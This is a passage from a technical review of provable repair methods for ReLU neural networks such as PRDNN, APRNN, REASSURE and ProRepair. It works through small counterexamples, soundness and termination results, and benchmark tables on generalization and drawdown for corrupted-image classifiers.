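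Goldberger and colleagues argue that a minimal change is less likely to alter the network's behavior on other inputs, but they do not prove it. Their own worked example is a counterexample. The network has two inputs, two ReLU units and two outputs, one for each label:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = −h₁ + h₂

At the input (3, 4), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, so the outputs are −2 and 2 and the network assigns label 2. The repair has to make y₁ at least as large as y₂. The smallest change to the output layer that does this has ℓ∞ size 1 and sets both of the weights on h₂ to zero. The outputs become h₁ and −h₁. Since h₁ is never negative, label 2 can no longer score higher than label 1 on any input. At (1, 0), for instance, the outputs change from −1 and 1 to 1 and −1.

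Repairing the hidden layer does far less harm here. Lowering both weights into h₂ by 2/7 brings h₂ to zero at (3, 4), which satisfies the requirement, and the network still chooses label 2 at (1, 0). The choice of layer therefore mattered more than making the smallest change within it. Goldberger and colleagues also found substantial damage in a trained digit classifier, where the smallest ℓ∞ change to the output layer that would alter its answer for one image lowered average accuracy from 97% to 87%.

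### Penalizing changes in the outputs

The linear program in APRNN minimizes changes in the outputs as well as in the parameters. Tao and colleagues join two lists of numbers into one vector:

(N′(x) − N(x) for every listed input x, θ′ − θ)

θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after the repair. The program minimizes a combination of the vector's largest entry and its normalized ℓ₁ norm. For a region repair, the listed inputs are the vertices of the polytopes. APRNN sometimes needs a preliminary step that moves the boundaries between linear regions until each polytope lies inside a single region. This step doesn't require specific outputs, so it relies on the penalty to keep the outputs at the vertices close to their original values.

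The output penalty covers only the inputs that the repair is meant to fix. Tao and colleagues describe small changes in parameters and outputs as a proxy for low drawdown, but their first example shows how this proxy can fail. Their repair of the three-unit network described earlier changes the weight into the first unit and the final bias, which raises the output by 0.3 for every positive input.

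A less harmful repair makes the same weight change but leaves the final bias alone and raises the first unit's bias from 0 to 0.6. It gives the same outputs as the published repair for negative inputs, including the two listed ones. For positive inputs, the rise in output shrinks from 0.3 at x = 0 to zero at x = 1.5, and beyond that the output does not change. The output penalty is the same for both repairs because it covers only the listed inputs. The parameter penalty is lower for the more harmful repair, because its parameter changes add up to 0.9 instead of 1.2.

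APRNN also lets the boundaries between linear regions move. Its program fixes which units are on for the listed inputs, but other inputs can cross a boundary, so the formula for their output may change altogether. Protecting particular inputs requires adding constraints on them to the program, as some later methods do.

### Confining the change to one region

Fu and Li use a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, to explain how REASSURE builds its patch:

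h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, h₂ = 2x₁ − x₂

y = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂)

The rule is that *y* must lie between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9), *y* is 2.6 and both units are on, so the faulty linear region A is the set of inputs where h₁ and h₂ are both at least zero. On A, *y* = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. A has corners (0.2, 0.4), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1), where *y* is 0, 2, 3 and 1.5.

The first step is to find an *affine patch* p(x) = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + d such that y + p obeys the rule everywhere on A. Because y and p are both affine on A, it is enough to check the four corners, and a linear program can find the patch whose largest absolute value on A is smallest. A single region always has a suitable patch, because p can make the output constant at any permitted value. In the example, the output at (1, 1) must fall by at least 1, so every suitable patch has a largest absolute value of at least 1.

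Fu and Li mistakenly give the patch −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which corrects the output at (1, 1) but breaks the rule by lowering the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3. The patch 0.25 − 1.25x₁ obeys the rule at all four corners, and its largest change is also 1.

The patch on its own would affect every input. The second step is therefore to build a *support network* that outputs 1 on A and falls to 0 just outside it. For each inequality hᵢ ≥ 0 that defines the region, it computes

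s(hᵢ) = ReLU(γhᵢ + 1) − ReLU(γhᵢ)

The function s(hᵢ) is 1 when hᵢ is at least 0, 0 when hᵢ is −1/γ or lower, and linear in between. The *slope parameter* γ sets how quickly it falls. The support network combines the two values as g = ReLU(s(h₁) + s(h₂) − 1), which is 1 only if both inequalities hold.

The last step combines patch and support. Let K be at least as large as the patch's absolute value anywhere in the input space, which here means K = 1. The repaired output is y plus

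ReLU(p − K(1 − g)) − ReLU(−p − K(1 − g))

On A, g is 1, so this expression equals p. Where g is 0, both ReLUs output zero, so the network's output is unchanged. In the border region between, the expression moves p towards zero by K(1 − g), stopping at zero.

For example, when γ = 10, the input (0.95, 0) has h₁ = −0.05 and lies outside A. Its original output of 1.9 already obeys the rule. Here g is 0.5 and p is about −0.94, so the repair lowers the output by 0.44, to 1.46. The new output also obeys the rule, but the change was unnecessary. At (0.9, 0), h₁ is −0.1 and the repair leaves the output at 1.8.

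The example also shows that a repair confined to a linear region can change outputs that were not faulty. The faulty inputs cover about 17% of the square, but the linear region A that contains them covers 55%, and the border for γ = 10 adds another 7%. Most inputs in A satisfied the rule before the repair, and the patch changes nearly all of their outputs. A repair that replaced *y* with 2 wherever *y* exceeded 2 would have the same largest change and would affect only the faulty inputs. That works here because the rule is a single limit on one output for the whole square.

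When neighboring regions both need repair, adding their patches p₁ and p₂ separately would apply both on the shared boundary. Fu and Li instead apply p₁ to both regions and then add p₂ − p₁ on the second, so the total there is p₂. They continue in the same way for more regions.

This precision makes the repaired network larger. Defining a linear region takes one inequality for every hidden unit, so the support network grows with the network being repaired. Tao and colleagues calculate that REASSURE adds 164,851 parameters for each repaired region of a digit classifier that originally had 89,610.

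### What the theorems about REASSURE guarantee

Fu and Li prove that for any repaired region A there is a number Γ such that, for every γ ≥ Γ, the side effects are limited in two ways:

- The output stays exactly the same on every linear region that does not touch A.
- Every linear region that obeyed the rule before the repair still obeys it afterwards.

The condition on γ is easiest to understand for regions that do not touch A. In a bounded input space, there is always a gap between such a region and A. The border shrinks as γ grows, so a large enough γ makes it narrower than the gap. In the two-input example, every other linear region touches A, at least at a corner, so the guarantee of identical outputs covers none of them. However, they all still satisfy the rule with the corrected patch.

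The theorem shows only that Γ exists. Fu and Li leave calculating a sufficient γ to future work, so a user who picks a value such as 10 cannot tell from the theorem whether it is large enough. A very large γ makes the border narrow, and the output has to return from its patched value to its original value across that border. A tiny change to an input near the edge of the region can then cause a large change in the output.

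By a further theorem, for large enough γ, no ReLU network that obeys the rule and is linear on A can have a smaller maximum change in output over the whole input space. This minimum depends only on the function the network computes, so multiplying and dividing weights as in the PRDNN example would not affect it. The theorem covers only the largest change, not the number of inputs whose outputs change. It also doesn't cover repairs that put a bend inside A, such as capping the output at 2.

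Both theorems guarantee that a repair preserves compliance with the rule, but not the network's accuracy. In the border, a classifier could switch from the right label to a wrong one that the rule also permits.

### The dispute over soundness

Fu and Li prove that REASSURE is *sound*, meaning that every network it returns meets the specification. Tao and colleagues dispute this and describe three kinds of failure:

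- Two listed points lie in the same linear region and have conflicting requirements. The tool does not notice the conflict and returns an incorrect network.
- Two input polytopes with different requirements overlap the same faulty linear region. The tool adds a patch for each, and the patches interfere.
- Two neighboring faulty regions have different requirements. On their shared boundary, the support networks can produce an output that violates both.

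Tao and colleagues give an example of a three-unit network in which the inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5 lie in the same linear region. The repaired outputs must be at most 0.4, at least 0.5 and at most 0.5, respectively. If the network stays linear across these inputs, the output at 3 is the average of the other two, so it can be at most 0.45. PRDNN keeps the region's boundaries, so it cannot meet the requirements. Its linear program has no solution, and it returns no network. APRNN can succeed by moving a boundary so that the three points no longer share a region.

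The problem at boundaries can arise even when a simple repair exists. Suppose a network outputs 4 on two neighboring regions, and the output must lie between 0 and 2 on the left one and between 1 and 3 on the right one. A constant output of 1.5 would satisfy both rules. The smallest patches are −2 on the left and −1 on the right. If REASSURE applies the left patch to both regions and then adds 1 on the right, the addition partly extends into a narrow strip of the left region. The output there lies between 2 and 3, above the left region's limit. Processing the regions in the opposite order would avoid the fault here.

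Much of the objection does not apply under Fu and Li's definitions, which assume a single set of permitted outputs for the whole specification, so no two requirements can conflict. The counterexamples all involve different requirements for different inputs, so they do not refute the theorem as Fu and Li state it. But a batch of misclassified digits normally includes several labels, each with its own set of permitted outputs, and the theorem does not cover such a batch.

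How much this matters depends on the repair. Two unrelated images rarely share a linear region in a network with hundreds of units, because each unit would have to be on for both or off for both. A user can also easily check for this before a repair. Conflicts at boundaries matter more in region repair, where neighboring linear regions fill each polytope, and a user would need to verify the finished network.

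### What repair in feature space gives up

For large networks, Fu and Li attach the patch after an intermediate layer. The layers up to that point turn the input into a list of *features*, and the later layers compute the output from them. The patch then covers a linear region of the later part of the network. The list of features is usually shorter than the input, so the linear program and the added network are smaller. The repair may also correct unlisted inputs whose features resemble those of the faulty one.

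In exchange, the method loses its guarantee of locality in the input space. The theorems still hold for features, but very different inputs can have similar or identical features. In Goldberger and colleagues' small network, the inputs (3, 4) and (10, 18) both give h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2. Any patch attached after that layer changes both outputs by the same amount, however narrow its border. The guarantee therefore protects only inputs that the early layers distinguish from the faulty one.

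## What a fix on some inputs implies about others

Researchers have two ways to support the claim that a repair corrects unlisted inputs. Some prove that the repaired network is right on every input in a region, including the unlisted ones. We can call this *coverage*. Others run the repaired network on held-out inputs and count how many more it now gets right, which gives the generalization scores described earlier. Coverage guarantees correct outputs only inside the region, whereas generalization can extend much further but guarantees nothing about any particular input.

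### What a point repair leaves open

A point repair guarantees the outputs at the listed inputs, but not at the inputs between them. Tao and colleagues show this with their three-unit network. In addition to the earlier rule for negative inputs, they require the output to stay between 0 and 0.4 for every *x* from 1.5 to 3. The original network outputs 0.25 at 1.5, which is allowed, and 0.5 at 3, which is too high. Repairing it at only these two points changes the outputs to 0.35 and 0.4, which are both allowed. But the graph bends at *x* = 2, where the output is now 0.53, above the limit.

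The original output at 2 was 0.5, so the repair made it worse. The repair also widened the faulty stretch, which used to run from 1.8 to 3 and now runs from about 1.64 to almost exactly 3.

Even the closest neighbors of a repaired point may be wrong. A linear program that minimizes the change tends to stop at the specification's limit. After the earlier repair, this network outputs exactly 0.1, the highest permitted value, at x = −1.5, but 0.102 at x = −1.51. A stricter requirement at the listed point would protect some neighbors, but how many depends on how steep the network's graph is there.

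### The linear region around a repaired point

REASSURE repairs a faulty input by correcting the whole linear region around it. If the input is a misclassified 7, the repaired network will classify everything in that region as a 7. To find the region, Fu and Li derive one inequality per hidden unit from the unit's weighted sum at the input and the rate at which that sum changes as the input moves.

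The region contains infinitely many inputs but may well contain no other test image, because a second image would have to turn the same hidden units on and off. The smallest digit network that Tao and colleagues repaired has 200 hidden units. If two images agreed on each unit with a probability of 95%, independently, they would agree on all 200 about once in 28,500 cases. With the 1,600 hidden units of the largest digit network, the chance would be practically zero. Real units are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the chance falls as the number of units grows.

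Distances in a 784-dimensional space have a similar effect. An input leaves the region as soon as one unit switches, so only the nearest of several hundred boundaries matters. But the distance between two images accumulates over all the pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 moves an image √784 = 28 times as far as changing one pixel by 0.1.

The experiments fit this explanation, although they do not measure the regions. Tao and colleagues gave REASSURE 500 faulty points from their experiment on rotated eights, each in a different linear region. The repair did not generalize at all, even to the same five digits at other angles, and it made the network 2,117 times as large. Ma and colleagues, who compare REASSURE to a lookup table, repaired a digit network for 15 kinds of image corruption, using 100 images for each. With REASSURE, accuracy on the generalization set did not change for ten of the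 15 kinds, and the largest gain was 0.67 points.

### Reducing a region to key points

PRDNN can repair a network on every input in a polytope that the user chooses, because its repairs don't move the boundaries between linear regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur cut the polytope along these boundaries and collect the vertices of all the pieces, which they call *key points*. Every input in a piece is a weighted average of the piece's vertices, and the repaired network is still affine on each piece, so its output is the same weighted average of the outputs at the vertices. Any weighted average of outputs that satisfy a set of linear inequalities also satisfies them, so the inequalities hold on the whole piece exactly when they hold at its vertices.

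Their example uses the one-input network whose output falls from 0 to −1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at −1. The new rule requires an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every *x* from 0.5 to 1.5. The bend at 1 cuts this interval into two pieces, so the key points are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. The point 1 appears twice because a PRDNN repair can make the output jump there, and the values on both sides have to obey the rule. With the same weight changes Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ as before, the repaired outputs are

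x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

x = 1, from the left: −1 − Δ₂

x = 1, from the right: −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄

x = 1.5: −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The requirement at 0.5 means Δ₂ must be at least −0.2, and the one on the left of 1 means it must be at most −0.2. Setting Δ₂ to −0.2 and leaving the other weights alone satisfies all four. The output now falls from −0.4 to −0.8 and rises again to −0.7 at x = 1.5. (The paper prints the left-hand formula for both sides of 1, but the answer is the same.)

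This reduction is exact, so if the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer of the value copy can make the network obey the rule on the whole region.

The number of key points depends on how often the boundaries cut the region. For 100 lines between clean digits and their foggy versions, Sotoudeh and Thakur needed 16,024 key points, or about 80 linear pieces per line. Listing the pieces took one second.

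The number of linear regions soon becomes unmanageable as the dimension grows. Citing theoretical results, Sotoudeh and Thakur expect an n-dimensional polytope to contain on the order of mⁿ linear regions, where m is the number of units. With 200 units, that is 200 regions for a line, 40,000 for a plane and 320 billion for a five-dimensional box, up to a constant factor. Their software lists the regions quickly for lines in large networks and for planes in medium-sized ones.

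The safety rule for the aircraft network N₂,₉ covers a five-dimensional region, so the repair targeted ten randomly chosen planes through it instead of the whole region. Even these produced more than 150,000 key points. A plane has no volume in a five-dimensional space, so the situations an aircraft meets will almost never lie exactly on one. Any errors the repair corrects off these planes are corrected by generalization, with no proof that the rule holds there.

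Tao and colleagues found that such a repair can leave faults between the planes. They used PRDNN to repair a network on 3,187 flat pieces, with 12,394 distinct vertices, inside their polytopes of rotated eights. The repaired network satisfied the rule on every piece but violated it elsewhere in the polytopes.

### Making the network linear on a polytope

APRNN moves the boundaries of the linear regions out of the polytope, so it doesn't need to list the regions. The user describes the polytope by its vertices. The method picks a reference point and records which units are on for it. It then works through the network in stages, looking for new parameters that give every vertex the same pattern. Each stage changes the weights of only one layer, along with biases from that layer onwards, so the conditions stay linear. If the earlier layers are linear on the polytope and a unit's sum is positive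 at every vertex, the sum is positive throughout the polytope. Once the whole polytope lies in one linear region, a final linear program corrects the outputs at the vertices.

In the three-unit network, the second unit switches on at x = 2, inside the interval from 1.5 to 3. APRNN changes this unit's weight from 1 to 0.75 and its bias from −2 to −2.25, so that it switches on at x = 3 instead. It then adjusts the final layer until the output is 0.1 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3. The graph between these two points is now a straight line, so every input in the interval obeys the rule.

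Requiring the network to be linear throughout the polytope is stricter than requiring it to obey the rule, since a network could be nonlinear there and still obey. The program may therefore have no solution even though a repair exists. Users can then try other reference points or divide the polytope into smaller ones. To enforce five safety properties of N₂,₉ over its whole valid input space, Tao and colleagues divided the space into boxes and each box into 120 simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalent of triangles. In five dimensions, a simplex has only six vertices, compared with 32 for a box. They repaired the network on all 27,600 simplices in 102 seconds.

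The running time is polynomial in the number of vertices, so the method can handle images if the polytope has few vertices. Each polytope of rotated eights has only seven. But seven points span at most six of the 784 dimensions, so the proof covers only blends of the seven rotated images. An eight rotated by 5° is not normally such a blend, because mixing the images at 0° and 10° gives two faint overlapping eights. After the repair, the network correctly classified 99.3% of the images of the same five digits rotated by whole-degree angles. The remaining errors must lie outside the covered polytopes, so covering the seven angles did not fix every angle between them.

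A user who wants the network to withstand small changes to any pixel needs a full box, in which every pixel varies independently. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ vertices, which is 65,536 for 16 pixels and 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, for a whole MNIST image. Ma and colleagues report that APRNN needed more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory for a single 16-dimensional region, where its linear program had over a billion coefficients.

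Inequalities describe the same box much more briefly. Two per pixel are enough, or 1,568 for an MNIST image. Fu and Li use this kind of description to compute patches without listing vertices. For example, to show that 3x₁ + x₂ is at most 4 when both variables are at most 1, we can add three times the first inequality to the second instead of checking corners. In general, linear programming duality says that

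max {c·x : ax ≤ b} = min {p·b : aᵀp = c, p ≥ 0}

where *p* lists the multipliers for the inequalities. REASSURE makes these multipliers additional unknowns in its linear program, so the program grows with the number of inequalities and not with the number of vertices.

This works only on a region where the network is affine. A robustness box usually contains very many such regions, and REASSURE would have to patch every faulty one. Tao and colleagues consider it impractical even to list them.

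### Repairing, verifying and splitting

ProRepair can repair a network on a box of inputs that contains many linear regions because it uses bounds instead of exact formulas. For each requirement on the outputs, a verifier computes an affine function of the input that is a lower bound on the margin by which the network meets the requirement. If this bound is at least zero everywhere in the box, the requirement holds there.

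The bounds are loose wherever a ReLU could be either on or off. If a unit's sum z lies between −1 and 1, the tightest straight line above its output is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 this line allows an output of 0.5, but the true output is 0. If we split the range at zero, the unit is always off in one half and always on in the other, and the error disappears. Smaller boxes therefore tend to have tighter bounds.

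In detail, the repair-and-split loop of Ma and colleagues uses these bounds as follows:

1. In each box where the verifier cannot confirm the rule, find the corner at which the lower bounds suggest the worst violation. Run the network there and keep the corner if it really breaks the rule.
2. Repair the network on all the counterexamples found.
3. Compute the bounds again for every box, and look for new counterexamples. If the bounds now confirm the rule in every box, return the network.
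4. Otherwise, split each unconfirmed box in half and go back to step 2 with the new counterexamples.

Rechecking every box matters because a repair in one can break another that the verifier had already confirmed. Splitting all dimensions at once would lead back to exponential growth, so the method splits only the one with the highest score:

score = width of the box in that dimension × size of its coefficients in the unconfirmed bounds

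On the aircraft networks, this took 150 steps on average, compared with 358 for splitting the widest dimension.

The loop returns no network if a point repair fails or if the number of boxes exceeds 10,000. It can also keep splitting boxes on which the network is already correct, because the bounds are too loose to prove it.

These limits depend much more on the verifier than on the number of corners. On color photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, Ma and colleagues tried to repair boxes in which 20 to 160 input values could vary, with 50 attempts at each size. All 50 attempts succeeded with 20 or 40 values, and 41 succeeded with 160. On the same dataset, APRNN repaired boxes with at most nine varying values.

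They also tried to repair MNIST boxes in which all 784 pixels could vary by up to 0.001, and succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. This is a large advance in the number of dimensions, but the boxes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighboring gray levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. A box around one such image therefore contains no other, and the proof covers only changes smaller than one gray level.

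### Does the search for counterexamples ever end?

ProRepair always stops because it has a budget. Without one, a method that repairs counterexamples until a verifier finds no more might run forever. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study when such a loop must end. They write the task as an optimization problem with infinitely many constraints:

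minimize J(θ) subject to s(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

θ stands for the parameters, J for an objective such as the training loss or the size of the weight change, and X for the region. The function s is at least zero exactly when an output satisfies the rule. Each round solves the same problem for the counterexamples found so far, then runs the verifier to look for another.

If the loop ends, its result is optimal. The last round minimized the cost under only some of the constraints, and the result turned out to satisfy all of them, so no network that obeys the full rule can cost less. (If each round finds only a local minimum, the final result is a local minimum too.) Whether the loop ends depends on the model, the region and the verifier:

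| Model | Region | Counterexample returned | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Closed polytope | Worst violation | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid unit | Box | Worst violation, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst violation | Open |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst violation | No |
| Any, even a linear model | Bounded | Any violation | No |

For linear models and single units, the proof again relies on vertices. The verifier can always choose a worst violation that lies at a vertex. Each vertex can appear only once, because later rounds must satisfy the requirement there, and there are finitely many vertices.

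The last row of the table comes from a simple model, N(x) = θ − x, whose output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1. The repair minimizes |θ| under this constraint, so the right answer is θ = 1. A verifier that returns the worst violation gives x = 1 in the first round, and the next round sets θ to 1. A verifier that returns any violation could give 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on toward 1/2. Each time, θ rises just enough to satisfy the latest counterexample, so it never passes 1/2 and the loop never ends.

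For unbounded regions, Boetius and colleagues give a small network with a single adjustable parameter θ and the outputs

y₁ = ReLU(2 − ReLU(θ)), y₂ = ReLU(ReLU(θ) − ReLU(x + 2))

The constraint is that y₁ + y₂ must be at least 1 for every real *x*, and the objective is to minimize y₁. Setting θ to 1 satisfies the constraint everywhere, with an objective value of 1. But for any finite list of inputs, a large enough θ satisfies the constraint with an objective value of 0. The loop therefore chooses a large θ, the verifier finds a violation at a larger *x*, and θ and *x* both grow without bound.

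A bounded region prevents this kind of escape, but the argument from vertices still doesn't apply. In a network with several layers, the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the region, and it moves whenever the weights change. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove termination for this class, which includes most rules for aircraft and images.

Their experiments showed no practical harm from using verifiers that return any violation rather than the worst one. Finding the worst violation often took fewer rounds, but each round took longer, and the simpler verifier was faster in most repairs of digit and aircraft networks. Searching for violations by gradient descent first, and calling the verifier only when that search found none, sped up repair of the digit network further. This search cannot prove that no violations remain, so the verifier still has to check the final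 network.

Where the vertex argument applies, it can replace the counterexample loop. Boetius and colleagues repaired 100 linear models that predict where a database stores a record. Each rule covers an interval, so checking its two ends is enough, and a single quadratic program finds the best repair whenever one exists. Under the tighter of two error limits, 72% of the models obeyed their rules after this repair, compared with 58% after repair with SpecRepair, which uses the loop. The loop therefore failed on at least 14 models that had a valid repair.

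### Inputs outside every proved region

No theorem about these repair methods gives the share of other foggy digits that a repair will correct. Some repairs still correct many of them, and a repair of the final layer shows how this can happen.

The final layer's output is an affine function of the features it receives. If a new image's features are a weighted average of the features of several repaired sevens, its outputs are the same weighted average of their outputs, so the network must classify it as a 7 too. New images will hardly ever meet this condition exactly, because with ten repaired sevens and 100 features, the averages span at most nine of the 100 dimensions. But an image whose features are close to such an average gets similar outputs, and the network will often classify it correctly as a result.

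Any other input whose features fall inside ProRepair's box of safe feature values is also classified correctly, although nobody has proved how many will. Ma and colleagues compared these boxes with single target points found by gradient descent. Both kept accuracy high, but repairs using boxes generalized better in every scenario they tested.

Statistical theory can provide a guarantee of a weaker kind, about the share of unseen inputs that break a rule. Boetius and colleagues point to a 2008 result by Campi and Garatti on problems that replace infinitely many constraints with a finite sample. For a convex problem with d unknowns and N constraints drawn independently at random, let V be the probability that the solution violates a new random constraint. Then, under mild conditions,

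P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

PRDNN's linear program is convex, so the result could apply to a point repair whose images are a random sample, provided the program has a solution for every such sample. But the guarantee is too weak to be useful for repair sets of the usual size. The final layer of the digit network with 200 hidden units has 1,010 weights and biases. If the repair set has fewer images than that, as in a repair with 100 images, the bound equals 1 and gives no information. Concluding with 95% confidence that at most 10% of new images break the rule would require about 10,600 repair images.

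A held-out test gives a far more precise answer with less data. With 9,000 randomly drawn foggy digits not used in the repair, the 95% margin of error on the repaired network's accuracy is at most about one percentage point, whichever repair method was used. But both the test and the theorem assume that future inputs come from the same source as the sample, so neither gives any assurance about a different kind of fog.

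## Tests on corrupted images, where errors share a cause

Errors on foggy images share a cause, so a repair that addresses it should also correct errors on foggy images not used in the repair. Most tests of generalization use corrupted images like these.

The table lists the main results in percentage points. A name such as 9×100 gives a digit network's number of layers and units per hidden layer.

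| Source and repair set | Network | Repair | Drawdown | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur: 100 lines from clean to foggy digits | 3×100 | PRDNN, layer 2 | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| | 3×100 | PRDNN, layer 3 | 5.9 | 46.0 |
| | 3×100 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 | 60.0 |
| | 3×100 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 | 37.7 |
| | 3×100 | Early-stopped fine-tuning, layer 2 (incomplete repair) | 0.4 | 12.9 |
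| Tao and colleagues: 100 foggy digits | 3×100 | APRNN | 1.3 | 31.5 |
| | 3×100 | PRDNN | 2.1 | 23.3 |
| | 9×100 | APRNN | 2.7 | 19.1 |
| | 9×100 | PRDNN | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| | 9×200 | APRNN | 1.4 | 24.7 |
| | 9×200 | PRDNN | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| | All three | REASSURE or lookup table | 0 | 0 |
| Tao and colleagues: five rotated foggy eights | 9×100 | APRNN, whole regions | −0.1 | 61.0 |
| | 9×100 | PRDNN, flat pieces | −0.1 | 54.0 |
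| | 9×100 | APRNN, 500 points | 0 | 48.9 |
| | 9×100 | REASSURE, 500 points | 0 | 0 |
| Ma and colleagues: 100 foggy digits | 6×100 | ProRepair | 1.8 | 58.7 |
| | 6×100 | APRNN | 2.6 | 33.0 |
| | 6×100 | PRDNN | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| | 6×100 | REASSURE | 0 | 0 |
| Ma and colleagues: average over 15 corruptions | 6×100 | ProRepair | 0.7 | 12.8 |
| | 6×100 | APRNN | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| | 6×100 | PRDNN | 2.5 | 1.5 |
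| | 6×100 | REASSURE | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tao and colleagues: 50 foggy photographs | ResNet152 | APRNN | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| | VGG19 | APRNN | 0.02 | 23.0 |
| Nawas and colleagues: 2,000 weather-corrupted photographs, four classes | ViT-L/32 | Last-layer linear program | 0.01 | 43.8 |
| | ViT-L/32 | Last-layer fine-tuning | 0.2 | 53.4 |
| | ViT-L/32 | Full fine-tuning | 76.8 | 24.7 |
| | ResNet152 | Last-layer linear program | 11.3 | 52.9 |
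| | ResNet152 | Last-layer fine-tuning | 77.9 | 56.6 |
| | VGG19 | Last-layer linear program | 1.0 | 50.1 |
| | VGG19 | Last-layer fine-tuning | 56.0 | 52.9 |

Only rows with the same repair set and network are comparable. PRDNN's generalization ranges from 6.6 to 46.0 points across three tests on foggy digits because the networks, repair sets and repaired layers differ. The rows for rotated eights show generalization on eights alone, and the rows for 50 foggy photographs show it on those same photographs with other amounts of fog.

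In every test, the developers of the newest method also ran the baselines, and they had more reason to tune their own method than the others. Thakur co-wrote the papers on PRDNN, APRNN and vision transformers, so for PRDNN, at least, the team behind the second test included one of the method's own developers. The ProRepair team included no developers of the methods it compared against.

### Lines from clean to foggy digits

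Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit-recognition network on 10, 25, 50 or 100 lines, each running from a clean digit to a foggy one. Their method, PRDNN, changed one of the last two layers, while the fine-tuning baseline changed all the weights. The baseline trained the network on as many random points from the lines as PRDNN had key points, and stopped once the network classified them all correctly.

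The paper concludes that PRDNN's minimal repairs cause much less forgetting than fine-tuning, and that any advantage fine-tuning has in generalization comes with higher drawdown. The results support this only in some settings. With a learning rate of 0.05, the three fine-tuning runs that finished lost between 31 and 56 percentage points of accuracy on clean digits. The fourth ran for half an hour without fitting its repair points and left a network that classified about 11% of clean digits correctly, close to chance.

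With a learning rate of 0.01, fine-tuning beat PRDNN's layer-3 repair on both measures for 25, 50 and 100 lines. Choosing between fine-tuning and the layer-2 repair involves a trade-off. With 100 lines, the fine-tuned network got about 80 fewer of the 10,000 clean digits right than the network with the layer-2 repair, but about 1,710 more of the foggy ones. PRDNN was better on both measures only with 10 lines, where its layer-2 repair had a drawdown of 1.3 and a generalization of 30.7, compared with 8.3 and 27.5 for fine-tuning.

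So this experiment shows that fine-tuning can fail badly with the wrong learning rate, not that provable repair beats it on drawdown and generalization. A user with a few hundred spare clean digits would notice such a failure at once and could try many settings, since each successful run took about three seconds or less. Without spare images, choosing a learning rate would be much riskier. PRDNN has no learning rate to choose, and its guarantee covers every point on the lines. But its user still has to choose a layer, and with 100 lines the drawdown ranged from 2.4 to 5.9 depending on the layer.

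The experiment also can't establish that minimality keeps PRDNN's drawdown low, because PRDNN changed one layer while ordinary fine-tuning changed all of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur also ran a variant of fine-tuning that changes one layer, penalizes large changes, and stops when accuracy on a held-out quarter of the repair points begins to drop. With 100 lines, its drawdown was at most 0.6 points, but its generalization was between 0.5 and 12.9 points and its efficacy was only 63% to 70%.

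Even that efficacy overstates the repair, because many sampled points lie near the clean end of a line, where the original network was already right. One of these runs had an efficacy of 62.7% although it hardly changed accuracy on either clean or foggy test digits. The original network therefore probably got around 60% of the sampled points right, and the best run corrected perhaps a quarter of the others. Early stopping kept drawdown low mainly by leaving most of the faults uncorrected.

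### One hundred foggy digits

Tao and colleagues used single foggy images instead of lines and compared APRNN with PRDNN, REASSURE and a lookup table. Before repair, the three networks correctly classified between 5% and 15% of the 100 listed images.

APRNN had lower drawdown and higher generalization than PRDNN on all three networks, by a wider margin on the two deeper ones. PRDNN's repair of the 9×100 network lowered accuracy on clean digits slightly more than it raised accuracy on foggy ones. Both methods changed the weights of the same layer in that network, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the result, although APRNN also adjusted the biases of later layers. On the 9×200 network, PRDNN changed the second layer and APRNN the seventh, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference.

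Random variation in the solver seems to have little effect. In *APRNN*, the guide to their code, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) report a run on the 9×200 network with the same drawdown as the published result and a generalization of 24.72 points, compared with the published 24.69.

REASSURE did no better than the lookup table on either measure and took far longer. It ran for eight minutes on the smallest network and more than four hours on the largest.

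This comparison left out fine-tuning, which had generalized best in the earlier experiment on lines. It therefore shows that APRNN improved on PRDNN, but not whether either does better than well-tuned gradient descent.

### Rotated eights and the size of REASSURE's networks

The experiment on five rotated foggy eights tested repairs of whole regions. The original network classified 36.5% of the other rotated eights correctly. APRNN repaired the full polytopes in 59 seconds and raised accuracy on those other eights to 97.5%.

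PRDNN could repair only flat pieces of the polytopes. It took 64 minutes and gained 54.0 points on the other eights, seven fewer than APRNN. On the same five eights at more angles, PRDNN gained 61.5 points and APRNN gained 63.5.

Tao and colleagues also ran APRNN on only 500 points from these regions, and it still gained 48.9 points on other eights. Sampling points from the rotated images was therefore enough to achieve most of the generalization, without a proof covering the whole region.

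REASSURE received the same 500 points and produced a network with 318,075,710 parameters, compared with 150,210 before the repair. The size of each patch explains this growth. For every faulty region, the support network has one inequality for each of the 800 hidden units, and the affine patch has one function for each of the ten outputs. Each of these needs 785 parameters (one for each pixel, plus a constant), and the patch needs one more number for its maximum size:

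785 × (800 + 10) + 1 = 635,851 parameters per region

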